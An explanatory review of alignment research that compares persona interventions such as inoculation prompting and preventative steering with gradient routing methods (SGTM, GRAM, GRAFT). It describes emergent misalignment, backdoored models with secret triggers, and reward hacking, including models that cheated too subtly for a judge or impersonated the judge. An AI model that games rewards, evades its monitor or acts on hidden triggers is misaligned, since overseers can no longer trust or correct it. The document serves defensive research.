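# Gradient- and Weight-Based Safety Methods Compared with Persona Interventions

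## Persona interventions, mechanical methods and how to compare them

Persona interventions and gradient- or weight-based methods both aim to control what a language model learns from training examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted, such as cheating, flattery or malice. Persona interventions are based on the idea that a model picks up a character from the text it trains on. The developer supplies the unwanted character during training, as an instruction or as a vector added to the model's internal state, and removes it afterwards. With gradient- and weight-based methods, the developer restricts which of the model's weights may change, or removes certain directions from the changes, without using a character.

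Persona interventions and mechanical methods aim at overlapping problems, which raises the question of whether the concept of a persona is needed. Facts about data, error signals and geometry may explain everything that persona interventions achieve. Finding out requires knowing exactly what persona interventions do and what it would take for a method without personas to do the same.

### Training, weights and activations

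A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a training text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so text to which the model gives high probability has a low loss.

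The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, and repeats this over many batches of text. Examples that the model already predicts well tend to produce small gradients, so they change the weights little. Developers first train on enormous text collections (pretraining) and then on a smaller, chosen set (fine-tuning). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, while in reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers and training favours the high-scoring ones.

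Activations are the intermediate values a network computes as it turns an input into a prediction. They vary with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which one can treat as a vector h with thousands of components. Many traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space, and adding a vector along one of these directions ("steering") strengthens or weakens the trait.

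An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Their product has low rank, so it can change W only in a restricted set of directions, and the developer has far fewer numbers to train.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of unwanted learning is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not disclose. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to code it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

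*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows that this spread is not specific to code. Training on bad advice in eight fields, including health and personal finance, produced the same spread, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. OpenAI's plain-language companion piece, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model began with freelance work, while the fine-tuned model began with robbing a bank, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

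Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and rerun in *Conditional misalignment*. One control used the same requests with secure answers. The other, the educational control, kept the same insecure answers but changed the user's messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the educational control was trained on the same insecure answers, the insecure code alone cannot explain why misalignment spreads.

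The educational data is a less clean control than it first looked, because in at least one model the educational framing seems to have tied misalignment to a context rather than preventing it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% on average when the same questions had a classroom framing. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed (0.3%), and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the classroom framing.

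### Supplying the trait during training

Inoculation prompting applies the lesson of the educational control as a training method. The developer takes a dataset that contains an unwanted trait and puts a short instruction to show that trait before the training examples. The developer then fine-tunes as usual, with the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique independently, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

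The clearest demonstration comes from a toy problem. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and they wanted the model to learn the capitals without the Spanish. With a neutral prompt during training, 2% of test replies came out in capitalised English. With "You always respond in Spanish" during training, 75% did, although not one training answer had been in English. (Those figures are for a test prompt that asks the model to be concise. Without that request, the rate was 35% against 1%, so the size of the effect depends on how one asks.)

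Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the instruction with a vector. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out the procedure for an "evil" trait. One first collects answers written under prompts that ask for evil, and answers written under prompts that ask for the opposite. One then runs the model over both sets, averages the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

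v = mean(h, evil answers) − mean(h, opposite answers)

The result is the trait's persona vector, v. During fine-tuning, the developer adds εv to the residual stream h at every token, where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on answers full of manipulation and cruelty, then had another language model score its replies for evil from 0 to 100. Without a defense, the model scored 91.7. Preventative steering lowered the score to 33.3, and inoculation prompting lowered it to 31.6. On milder data, the model scored 34.3 without a defense, 1.3 with preventative steering and 2.0 with inoculation prompting. Protection on the harsher data was incomplete partly because the researchers chose a strength for both methods that still let the model learn a harmless habit, writing in capitals, about half as well as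 it otherwise would. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil but also most of the capitals.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains preventative steering by saying that the added vector relieves the model of the need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Grant and colleagues found that steering and inoculation, which uses an instruction instead of a vector, affect training differently, although the same reasoning seems to apply to both. They measured which way training pushes the activations along the evil direction. Undefended training pushed them further towards evil (an average cosine of 0.0122), steering reversed the push (−0.0214), and inoculation brought it close to zero (0.0023) while changing the gradient more diffusely across other directions.

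### Two accounts of why this works

On the persona account, a model learns to represent many characters during pretraining because its training text contains many. Fine-tuning on insecure code has to make such code more probable. Strengthening the representation of a malicious or reckless character does this and lowers the loss, but it also makes that character's other behaviour more probable, so the model starts recommending bank robbery. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would act elsewhere. On this view, an inoculation prompt or the educational request gives the bad answers another explanation, which makes training less likely to change the assistant's default character.

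Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separately interpretable directions. Out of 2.1 million directions, they identified the ten that most strongly control misalignment. The strongest, the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% and could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

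Steering shows that a direction controls behaviour. The further claim that the direction represents a character relies on people and other models interpreting the passages that activate it. Most of the other nine directions in the GPT-4o study respond to sarcasm or fiction, which one could as easily call a tone or a genre. The persona interpretation is plausible, but the steering experiment does not establish it.

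The mechanical account leaves characters out. Its fullest statement is in Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point π₀. The best attainable model is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

for an input x and a response y. Suppose that the reward adds up contributions from several concepts, and that one of them, u, is unwanted. If a prompt already raises the probability of responses that contain u by about as much as the reward would, then the reward for u is used up before any weight changes. Training only has to learn what is left. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" and argue that steering, reward shaping (subtracting a score for u from the reward) and data filtering all do the same thing at different points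 in the pipeline. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, and all four interventions reduced them, although filtering out individual tokens worked less reliably for diffuse traits. Reward shaping and filtering tell the model nothing about who it is, and this is the strongest point in the account's favour.

Tan and colleagues offer a similar but looser explanation, that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so puts less pressure on the model to change everywhere. The educational control also fits this explanation, because insecure code is a likely reply to a request for insecure code, so its loss is low and the model has little left to learn. Both accounts predict this result, so the control is not evidence for one over the other.

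The mechanical account also has gaps. Its formula includes a concept u but does not specify what u is, so it could be a persona. The account does not explain why training on insecure code should reward a concept broad enough to include admiration for Nazis. Its simplest version, in which a defence works by lowering the loss on the bad examples, does not hold for steering. Grant and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.703 on the evil data. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.358, but steering at the strength that protected the model raised it to 3.968.

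A mechanical explanation for that discrepancy exists, though. Because steering adds εv at every position, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∇L with respect to hₜ, v⟩

where t runs over the token positions. As ε grows, the loss falls for as long as training would push the activations towards the trait, and it starts to rise at the point where that push changes sign. In the experiment the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the measured push changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Beyond that, the vector supplies more evil than the data call for, and training pushes back. Preventative steering at full strength is therefore closer to overcorrection than to relief, which also fits with what it left behind: without the vector, the steered model's activations lay further from the evil direction than those of the original model.

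### Six effects to account for

Research on persona interventions has found several distinct effects, some far better established than others. A mechanical method that lowers one misalignment score has matched few of them, and a candidate explanation should be tested against them all.

1. Selective learning. Training keeps the wanted trait and suppresses the unwanted one, even when every example contains both, as with the Spanish answers in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found in four settings that inoculation left the desired capabilities largely intact. Selectivity has limits, however, and in GPT-4.1 an inoculation against Spanish also weakened the capitals.

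2. Prevention by supply. Providing a trait from outside during training keeps the weights from acquiring it. The dose matters: prompts that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training protect better against it, according to Wichers and colleagues, and in the steering experiments of Grant and colleagues the evil score fell from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9.

3. Spread to unlabelled cases. Suppression reaches examples that nobody marked as bad. This effect belongs first of all to gradient routing, a method that lets chosen examples update only chosen parameters, and the evidence for it in persona interventions is thin. The nearest thing is a backdoor experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which half of the training examples contained insecure code behind a secret trigger. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" gave protection without anyone having to know which examples were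 poisoned. But such an instruction has to stand before clean and poisoned examples alike, so it covers the unlabelled cases directly and nothing needs to spread.

4. Dependence on meaning. An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but left out the mention of flawed code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Meaning is not the whole story, since *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that credits part of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt.

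5. Leftover triggers. The trait often survives behind a prompt that resembles the training context, as the 7.1% in the educational control illustrates. The resemblance can be superficial: in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which marks bad data with an invented token, negating the training prompt often still brought misaligned behaviour out. Prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the inoculated one seem the likeliest to do so, though the evidence in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) is correlational.

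6. Broad spread and its prevention. Misalignment travels from a narrow dataset to unrelated domains, and an intervention can stop it on the way. Tan and colleagues used one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend) and unpopular tastes in art and music. Broad misalignment fell sharply in all three, while the models went on writing insecure code. The dataset on tastes is the awkward one for any explanation, since nothing in a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos is harmful.

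### What counts as reproducing an effect

If a gradient-based method also stops misalignment from spreading, there are three increasingly strict standards for judging how closely it reproduces a persona intervention. The weakest is the same outcome, meaning that the method lowers the same scores by a similar amount. The second adds the same side effects, including damage to harmless traits and triggers that still work. The strictest is the same response when the supposed cause varies. If inoculation works because the prompt describes the trait, then a prompt that describes something else should fail, and a mechanical counterpart should have a corresponding ingredient whose removal makes it fail in the same way.

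Even the two persona interventions match on only one of these standards. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting had nearly the same outcome in the tests by Grant and colleagues (33.3 and 31.6), but their side effects and causes differed. When the researchers continued training an already evil model on more evil data, steering left it 61.0 points lower than undefended training would have, and inoculation only 0.7 points lower (a single fixed prompt, instead of prompts drawn from a set of three, did somewhat better on a moderately evil model). Deleting the gradient's component along the evil direction throughout training weakened steering, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, but barely changed the score for inoculation, which went from 1.2 to 1.1. Since two methods built on the same idea can agree only in outcome, a similar outcome from a persona intervention and a mechanical method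 is weak evidence that they work alike.

It is even weaker as evidence against personas. The persona account is a claim about what changes inside the model, however anyone describes the procedure that changes it. A developer who masks certain gradients or projects out certain directions may be preserving a persona representation without knowing it. Grant and colleagues used no prompt or steering, but forced the gradient's component along one direction to point away from the trait during a single pass through the evil data. The evil score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing the component the other way on harmless data gave a score of 97.7, and doing either along a random direction had no effect. The operation is only arithmetic on gradients, but the direction was the persona vector, which the researchers had built from answers written in an evil character.

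The success of inoculation prompts also does not confirm the persona account, because they work even on traits like writing in Spanish or in capital letters, which are hard to attribute to a character.

A method that stops misalignment from spreading broadly while the persona directions remain free to move would count against the persona account, as would a model that still becomes broadly misaligned after those directions are removed. Tests of the persona subspace look for such results. The mechanical account needs to predict results from quantities that can be computed without first naming a character, and it has partly succeeded. Grant and colleagues used gradients measured before any fine-tuning to predict that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that a sycophancy vector would do little against evil. Both predictions held. The evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2,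 while the sycophancy vector cut evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. But they measured those gradients along persona vectors, so the predictions still relied on directions taken from the persona account.

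## Gradient routing in pretraining

In gradient routing, a developer labels some training examples and decides in advance which weights those examples may change. The method needs no prompt or persona vector. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced it as a way to concentrate a chosen kind of knowledge in a known region of a network, so that deleting the region deletes the knowledge. Most of the work on language models concerns subjects such as virology and starts from untrained networks, which is a different problem from stopping a finished chatbot from turning malicious. The method is still relevant here because labelling part of the examples on a subject seems to control where the model stores what it learns from the unlabelled ones.

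### Masking the backward pass

Each training step has two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction and the loss. In the backward pass, the chain rule carries the derivative of the loss back through every intermediate value until it reaches the weights. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and rescales derivatives on the way back, by amounts that depend on the example. Write D(v) for the rescaled derivative of the loss with respect to an intermediate value v, with D(L) = 1 at the loss itself. For example i,

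D(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

where u runs over the values that v feeds into directly. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection, for that example only.

In code, the method takes one extra line per layer. If act is a layer's output and m is the mask for the current example, the layer passes on

m · act + (1 − m) · stopgrad(act)

where stopgrad returns its input unchanged but lets no derivative through. The two shares always add up to act, so the prediction is the same whatever the mask. The derivative travels only through the first share. Where m is 0, the layer helps to predict the example and learns nothing from it.

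Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge with a method they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of simple children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They added randomly initialised neurons to chosen layers, then trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the tree stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. Finally, they deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model for a few steps on stories without trees to repair the damage.

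Anyone who can label the tree stories could instead leave them out of training, and this filtering was the most robust method when every tree story was labelled. The researchers then hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled tree stories as ordinary ones. In this setting, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, and the loss stayed higher after they retrained each model on 64 tree stories. However, routing also worsened the loss on all the other stories, and more so as they routed more data.

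Very narrow labels also had broad effects. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one component of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that component included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.939) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.687), but 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After retraining on two biology texts as well, the loss on biology was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for web text. The increase on biology was almost as large (0.171) when they left the 20 routed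 tokens out of the calculation, so the damage extended beyond those words.

### Two toy models

An unlabelled tree story can update every weight in the network, so one would expect the general weights to learn about trees from it. Two mechanisms could prevent this, and a few lines of arithmetic distinguish them.

Suppose a model predicts (a + b)x, where a stands for the general weights and b for the added ones. Both start at 0, the input x is always 1, the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step then moves a weight by half of the remaining error. Three flagged examples, routed to b, raise it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the next example is identical but unflagged, the error is only 0.125, so a moves by 0.0625. Without routing, the first example would have moved both weights to 0.5 and reduced the error to 0, so a would have ended at 0.5.

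Deleting b therefore leaves a model that predicts 0.0625 with routing and 0.5 without. Filtering does no better than ordinary training here. If the developer discards the three flagged examples, the error on the unflagged copy is still the full 1, so training on it moves a by 0.5. More unflagged copies would raise a further.

The general weight, a, learns little because b already accounts for most of the target. This is the "explaining away" of Bhalla and colleagues, with weights instead of a prompt. The effect depends on b contributing to the prediction. If b were switched off for unflagged examples, the error would be 1 again and a would move by 0.5. Something like this seems to have happened with DEMix, an older method that Cloud and colleagues used for comparison. DEMix gives each domain its own block of neurons and activates only one block per input. Unless every tree story was labeled,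 deleting DEMix's tree block lowered the loss on tree stories, because the other block had learned about trees from a much larger set of texts.

But the toy model does not show absorption in the sense of parameters that already carry a feature taking most of the later updates for it. The unflagged example moved a and b by exactly the same amount. All that happened is that the error shrank. (Cloud and colleagues use the word more loosely. In their account, routed features reduce the error on related unrouted data, so the network does not learn those features elsewhere, and they add that absorption may also amplify the features that cause it.)

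For absorption proper, let each part be a product of two weights, as happens whenever one layer feeds another. The prediction is now a₁a₂ + b₁b₂. The derivative with respect to b₁ is proportional to b₂, and the other way round, so for an error e and a small learning rate η, the product b₁b₂ grows by about

ηe(b₁² + b₂²)

per step. If routing has already brought both of b's weights to 0.9, this is 1.62ηe. If both of a's weights are still at 0.1, the corresponding growth is 0.02ηe, which is 81 times slower. Both parts face the same error, so the whole difference comes from the head start. With a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, a single unflagged example adds 0.152 to the large part and 0.002 to the small one.

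It is unclear how much of this carries over to real training. The factor of 81 applies to plain gradient descent, but language models are mostly trained with optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If that rescaling made all four weights move by the same small amount, the large part would grow only nine times as fast as the small one. In the toy model, the flagged and unflagged examples also need exactly the same feature. In a language model, which examples count as similar depends on what the model has learned so far.

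### Selective Gradient Masking

Cloud and colleagues mask activations, which has two drawbacks. Masking an activation also blocks the gradient to everything before it, including weights that should be updated. And the matrix that writes the layer's output to the residual stream can still be updated by the flagged examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applies the mask to the weights instead. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes all gradients normally, then sets some to zero before the optimiser updates the weights.

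SGTM reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) for the knowledge to be removed. When an example is labeled as belonging to the unwanted domain, SGTM updates only the reserved weights. When an example is confidently labeled harmless, SGTM switches the reserved weights off during the forward pass, so the general weights learn to work without them. All other examples update the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

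Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer, and hid a varying share of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled data. Filtering deteriorated quickly when even a few Spanish stories slipped through. SGTM deteriorated more slowly and removed more Spanish than filtering at every error rate above zero, but it also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish stories missed, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's four-fifths of the way through training.

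The researchers estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to reach the same loss. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, and it was lower in the 64-million-parameter model than in smaller models, which had as few as 8 million parameters.

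These leakage figures probably make the method look more effective than it is. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without showing that the knowledge is gone. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by training one adjustment per vocabulary item after deletion, but they did not do so when they measured leakage. Spanish is also an easy target because so many of its words never occur in the English stories.

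A classifier can also mislabel text by flagging harmless examples. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error together. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Filtering preserved English better over most of the range, but the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

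The most realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, and the researchers tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They didn't have to add labeling errors, because articles on medicine or chemistry already contain plenty of biology. A weak filter discarded only the biology articles, while a strict filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the share of training compute that an ordinary model could have done without and still matched each method's loss. A high figure means the model trained with that method knows little about the subject.

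| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the saved compute. All three methods removed most of the biology by this measure, with SGTM removing slightly more than the two filters. Its main advantage over the strict filter is that it kept much more of the neighbouring subjects (middle column), though the weak filter kept even more. Repeating the experiment with articles on military history and warfare gave a similar pattern.

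High loss after deletion could also mean that the knowledge is still present but disconnected, in which case a little fine-tuning should bring it back. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on an even mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal representations of the unwanted subject, took 50.

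SGTM might have recovered slowly because it was a weaker model overall, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then took about as many steps to recover as the weak-filter model, but SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first. The researchers took this to mean that deletion had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

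### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea from one removable region to several. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small block of neurons per sensitive domain to every layer, alongside the general block. A developer can serve one trained model in different versions, with the virology module switched on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

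When the model trains on a virology text, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training on the text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the general weights as always frozen on such text. In the main experiments, Roland and colleagues updated the general weights on sensitive batches with a probability of 0.3 for children's stories and 0.5 for realistic data. On general text, GRAM sometimes also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the model's ordinary abilities do not depend on which modules are present.

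Freezing the general weights less often improves the model but makes deleting a module less effective. Roland and colleagues measured both effects with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as the ordinary one. On the stories, as they raised the probability of updating the general weights from 0 (always frozen) to 1 (never frozen), the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics with an active module. It also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose module they had deleted. After a short round of fine-tuning on those topics, the ratio was 0.78 for the model trained with constant freezing and 0.97 for the one trained without any, which had recovered almost all of its performance on them.

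With the intermediate setting of 0.3, a 26-million-parameter model nearly matched filtering. Its ratio on deleted topics was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for models that had never seen them, and after renewed fine-tuning the ratios were 0.86 and 0.87. For MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be maximally uncertain about the unwanted text, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98 after renewed fine-tuning.

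The realistic experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code (a stand-in for specialised software). GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, with a fifth of the training compute, because filtering needs a separate run for each of the five versions compared. It also resisted fine-tuning on 512 passages from a deleted domain about as well as filtering did, whereas the same fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

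Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone and then added one LoRA adapter per domain, which a developer can attach or leave off. With complete labels, this method matched both GRAM and filtering on general text and on the kept and removed domains, without any routing. The researchers note that their setting suits low-rank adapters because it uses small amounts of specialised text and a single pass over the data.

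LoRA kept pace at larger sizes too. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout. The larger the model, the further its ratio on removed domains fell, and the less fine-tuning restored. Several qualifications apply:

- The two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion, rest on a single run each.
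- The fine-tuning attack used the same 512 passages at every size, so it became weaker relative to the amount of training data.
- The ratios are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in their own summary of the work, larger models still predict the removed domains better than smaller ones.
- At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the domain it was meant to keep. The researchers put this down to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, without a matching change in how often they sampled the sensitive data.

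GRAM and LoRA performed differently in two tests. With all the domains switched on at once, GRAM's performance held steady, while the summed LoRA adapters interfered with one another and performance fell in every domain. The second test, which is more important for absorption, removed half of the labels.

For this test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and treated a random half of the data as unlabelled. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, whatever it was about. GRAM activated and updated the whole network, including every module, on unlabelled text. With all the modules deleted, GRAM's ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. The researchers had to shrink the modules from 10% of the ordinary layer's width to 1.25% to get a good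 result, so the method does not carry over between settings unchanged.

In a smaller experiment with complete labels, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and also trained small neuron blocks the way they normally trained LoRA. Results depended on the training procedure and hardly changed with the type of module. GRAM's advantage with half the labels therefore probably comes from having the module present while the network trains on unlabelled text.

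### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

There is good evidence that partial labels can protect against unlabelled data. All three studies found this effect, with different data and different ways of masking. The tests in which researchers deliberately hid labels used models of up to 400 million parameters. In the tree story experiments, the effect also persisted after retraining. The studies are not fully independent, since Alex Cloud is an author of all three. In most of the tests, labels were also missing at random, so an unlabelled tree story looks just like a labelled one. A real classifier tends to miss unusual cases, which may resemble the labelled ones less. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question, and the Wikipedia experiment comes closest to testing them.

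The evidence that absorption is the cause is much weaker. Absorption and a shrinking error both predict GRAM's 0.60, which Roland and colleagues attribute to absorption. In the half-labelled test, the virology module helped to predict unlabelled virology text, so the general weights had less left to learn from it, even if they received their full share of every update. With LoRA, the general weights were trained on the same text before any adapter existed, like *a* in the first toy model with *b* switched off. The comparison shows that having the module active helps, but not where the updates went. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether the absorption explanation would hold up under direct investigation.

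The only direct measurement comes from Shilov and colleagues. They ran unseen English and Spanish stories through a trained SGTM model with no mask and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights it would change. In the reserved weights, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients than English text did. Spanish text also produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the general weights. They regard this as confirmation of absorption.

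The measurement shows that the reserved weights had specialised. However, the model came from a run with perfect labels, so the result gives little evidence about how unlabelled examples behave while the weights are still specialising. It also doesn't explain why the general weights received relative gradients of similar size from both languages, which is surprising if they learn almost nothing from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

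The size of the gradient relative to the weights also fails to reveal the mechanism in the second toy model. Each part has two weights, w₁ and w₂, with length √(w₁² + w₂²), and its gradient has length e√(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio is therefore e for both parts, although the large part grows 81 times as fast as the small one. A measurement like the one in the bilingual model would miss this kind of absorption, so the effect it found must have another source, such as reserved neurons that are active only on Spanish text.

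A cleaner test would keep the module active on unlabelled text but prevent it from learning. If the general weights still picked up almost nothing, the shrinking error would be enough to explain this. If they picked up much more than usual, the module's own learning must have been limiting what they picked up. Until someone runs such a test, absorption is plausible, but the evidence for it is only suggestive.

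### From knowledge to character

Gradient routing shows that suppression can spread from labelled to unlabelled data, and the method is described without reference to a character. The data was labelled by topic, language or single token, and both candidate explanations for the spread involve only errors and weights. There is little evidence of such spread from persona interventions, so it is a new effect for the persona account to explain. Gradient routing does not address emergent misalignment, the central effect that the persona account is used to explain.

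In the half-labelled test, the module supplies virology while the network learns from unlabelled text, and the developer then deletes the module, just as they remove the vector after preventative steering. But the module first had to learn virology from labelled text, while a steering vector or a prompt draws on a trait the model already has.

That difference may matter for absorption. In these experiments every weight started from scratch, so routing could give the module a head start over the rest of the network. Fine-tuning begins with a model that has already learned to represent many kinds of speaker. If it works like the second toy model, the existing representation of, say, a malicious character has the head start, and a newly added module is the part with weights of 0.1. New training on insecure code would mostly strengthen the old representation. Absorption would then mechanically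 explain the persona account's central claim. This is speculation, since none of the three studies looked for persona representations.

The outcome measures also don't carry over easily to character traits. Researchers judged removal almost entirely by how well a model predicts text about a subject. But a model that predicts villains' dialogue badly might still behave badly, and a well-behaved assistant needs to predict such dialogue to understand a novel. Deleting everything a model knows about malice could also make it worse at recognising malice in others. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could get around their method by putting the missing information into the prompt. For virology, that means finding and supplying a good deal of expertise, but for a character trait, a single sentence may be enough.

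It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say that instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback could strengthen or erode it, and Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models. Cloud and colleagues routed two behaviours of a simple reinforcement-learning agent to separate modules, but that agent moved around a small grid and had no language or character.

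## Gradient routing against reward hacking: the GRAFT experiments

Gradient routing is harder to apply to a finished language model than to an untrained one, because the finished model's weights already hold some tendency towards whatever the developer wants to keep out. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to finished models as GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) and used it against reward hacking. They also trained models with inoculation prompting and preventative steering on one of the same tasks, so their results allow a comparison between routing and persona interventions.

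### The trouble with penalties

In reinforcement learning, developers can discourage cheating by running a monitor over the model's attempts and subtracting reward from those it flags. But monitors can miss some of the cheating. Suppose a model has two ways to cheat, each worth a reward of 1, and the monitor catches only one. A penalty of 2 lowers the reward for the detectable cheat to −1 and leaves the other at 1, so training pushes the model towards the undetected cheat. Discarding the flagged attempts has much the same effect, since all the cheating left in the data is undetected. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites models that learned to cheat too subtly for an AI judge to notice, and others that impersonated the judge.

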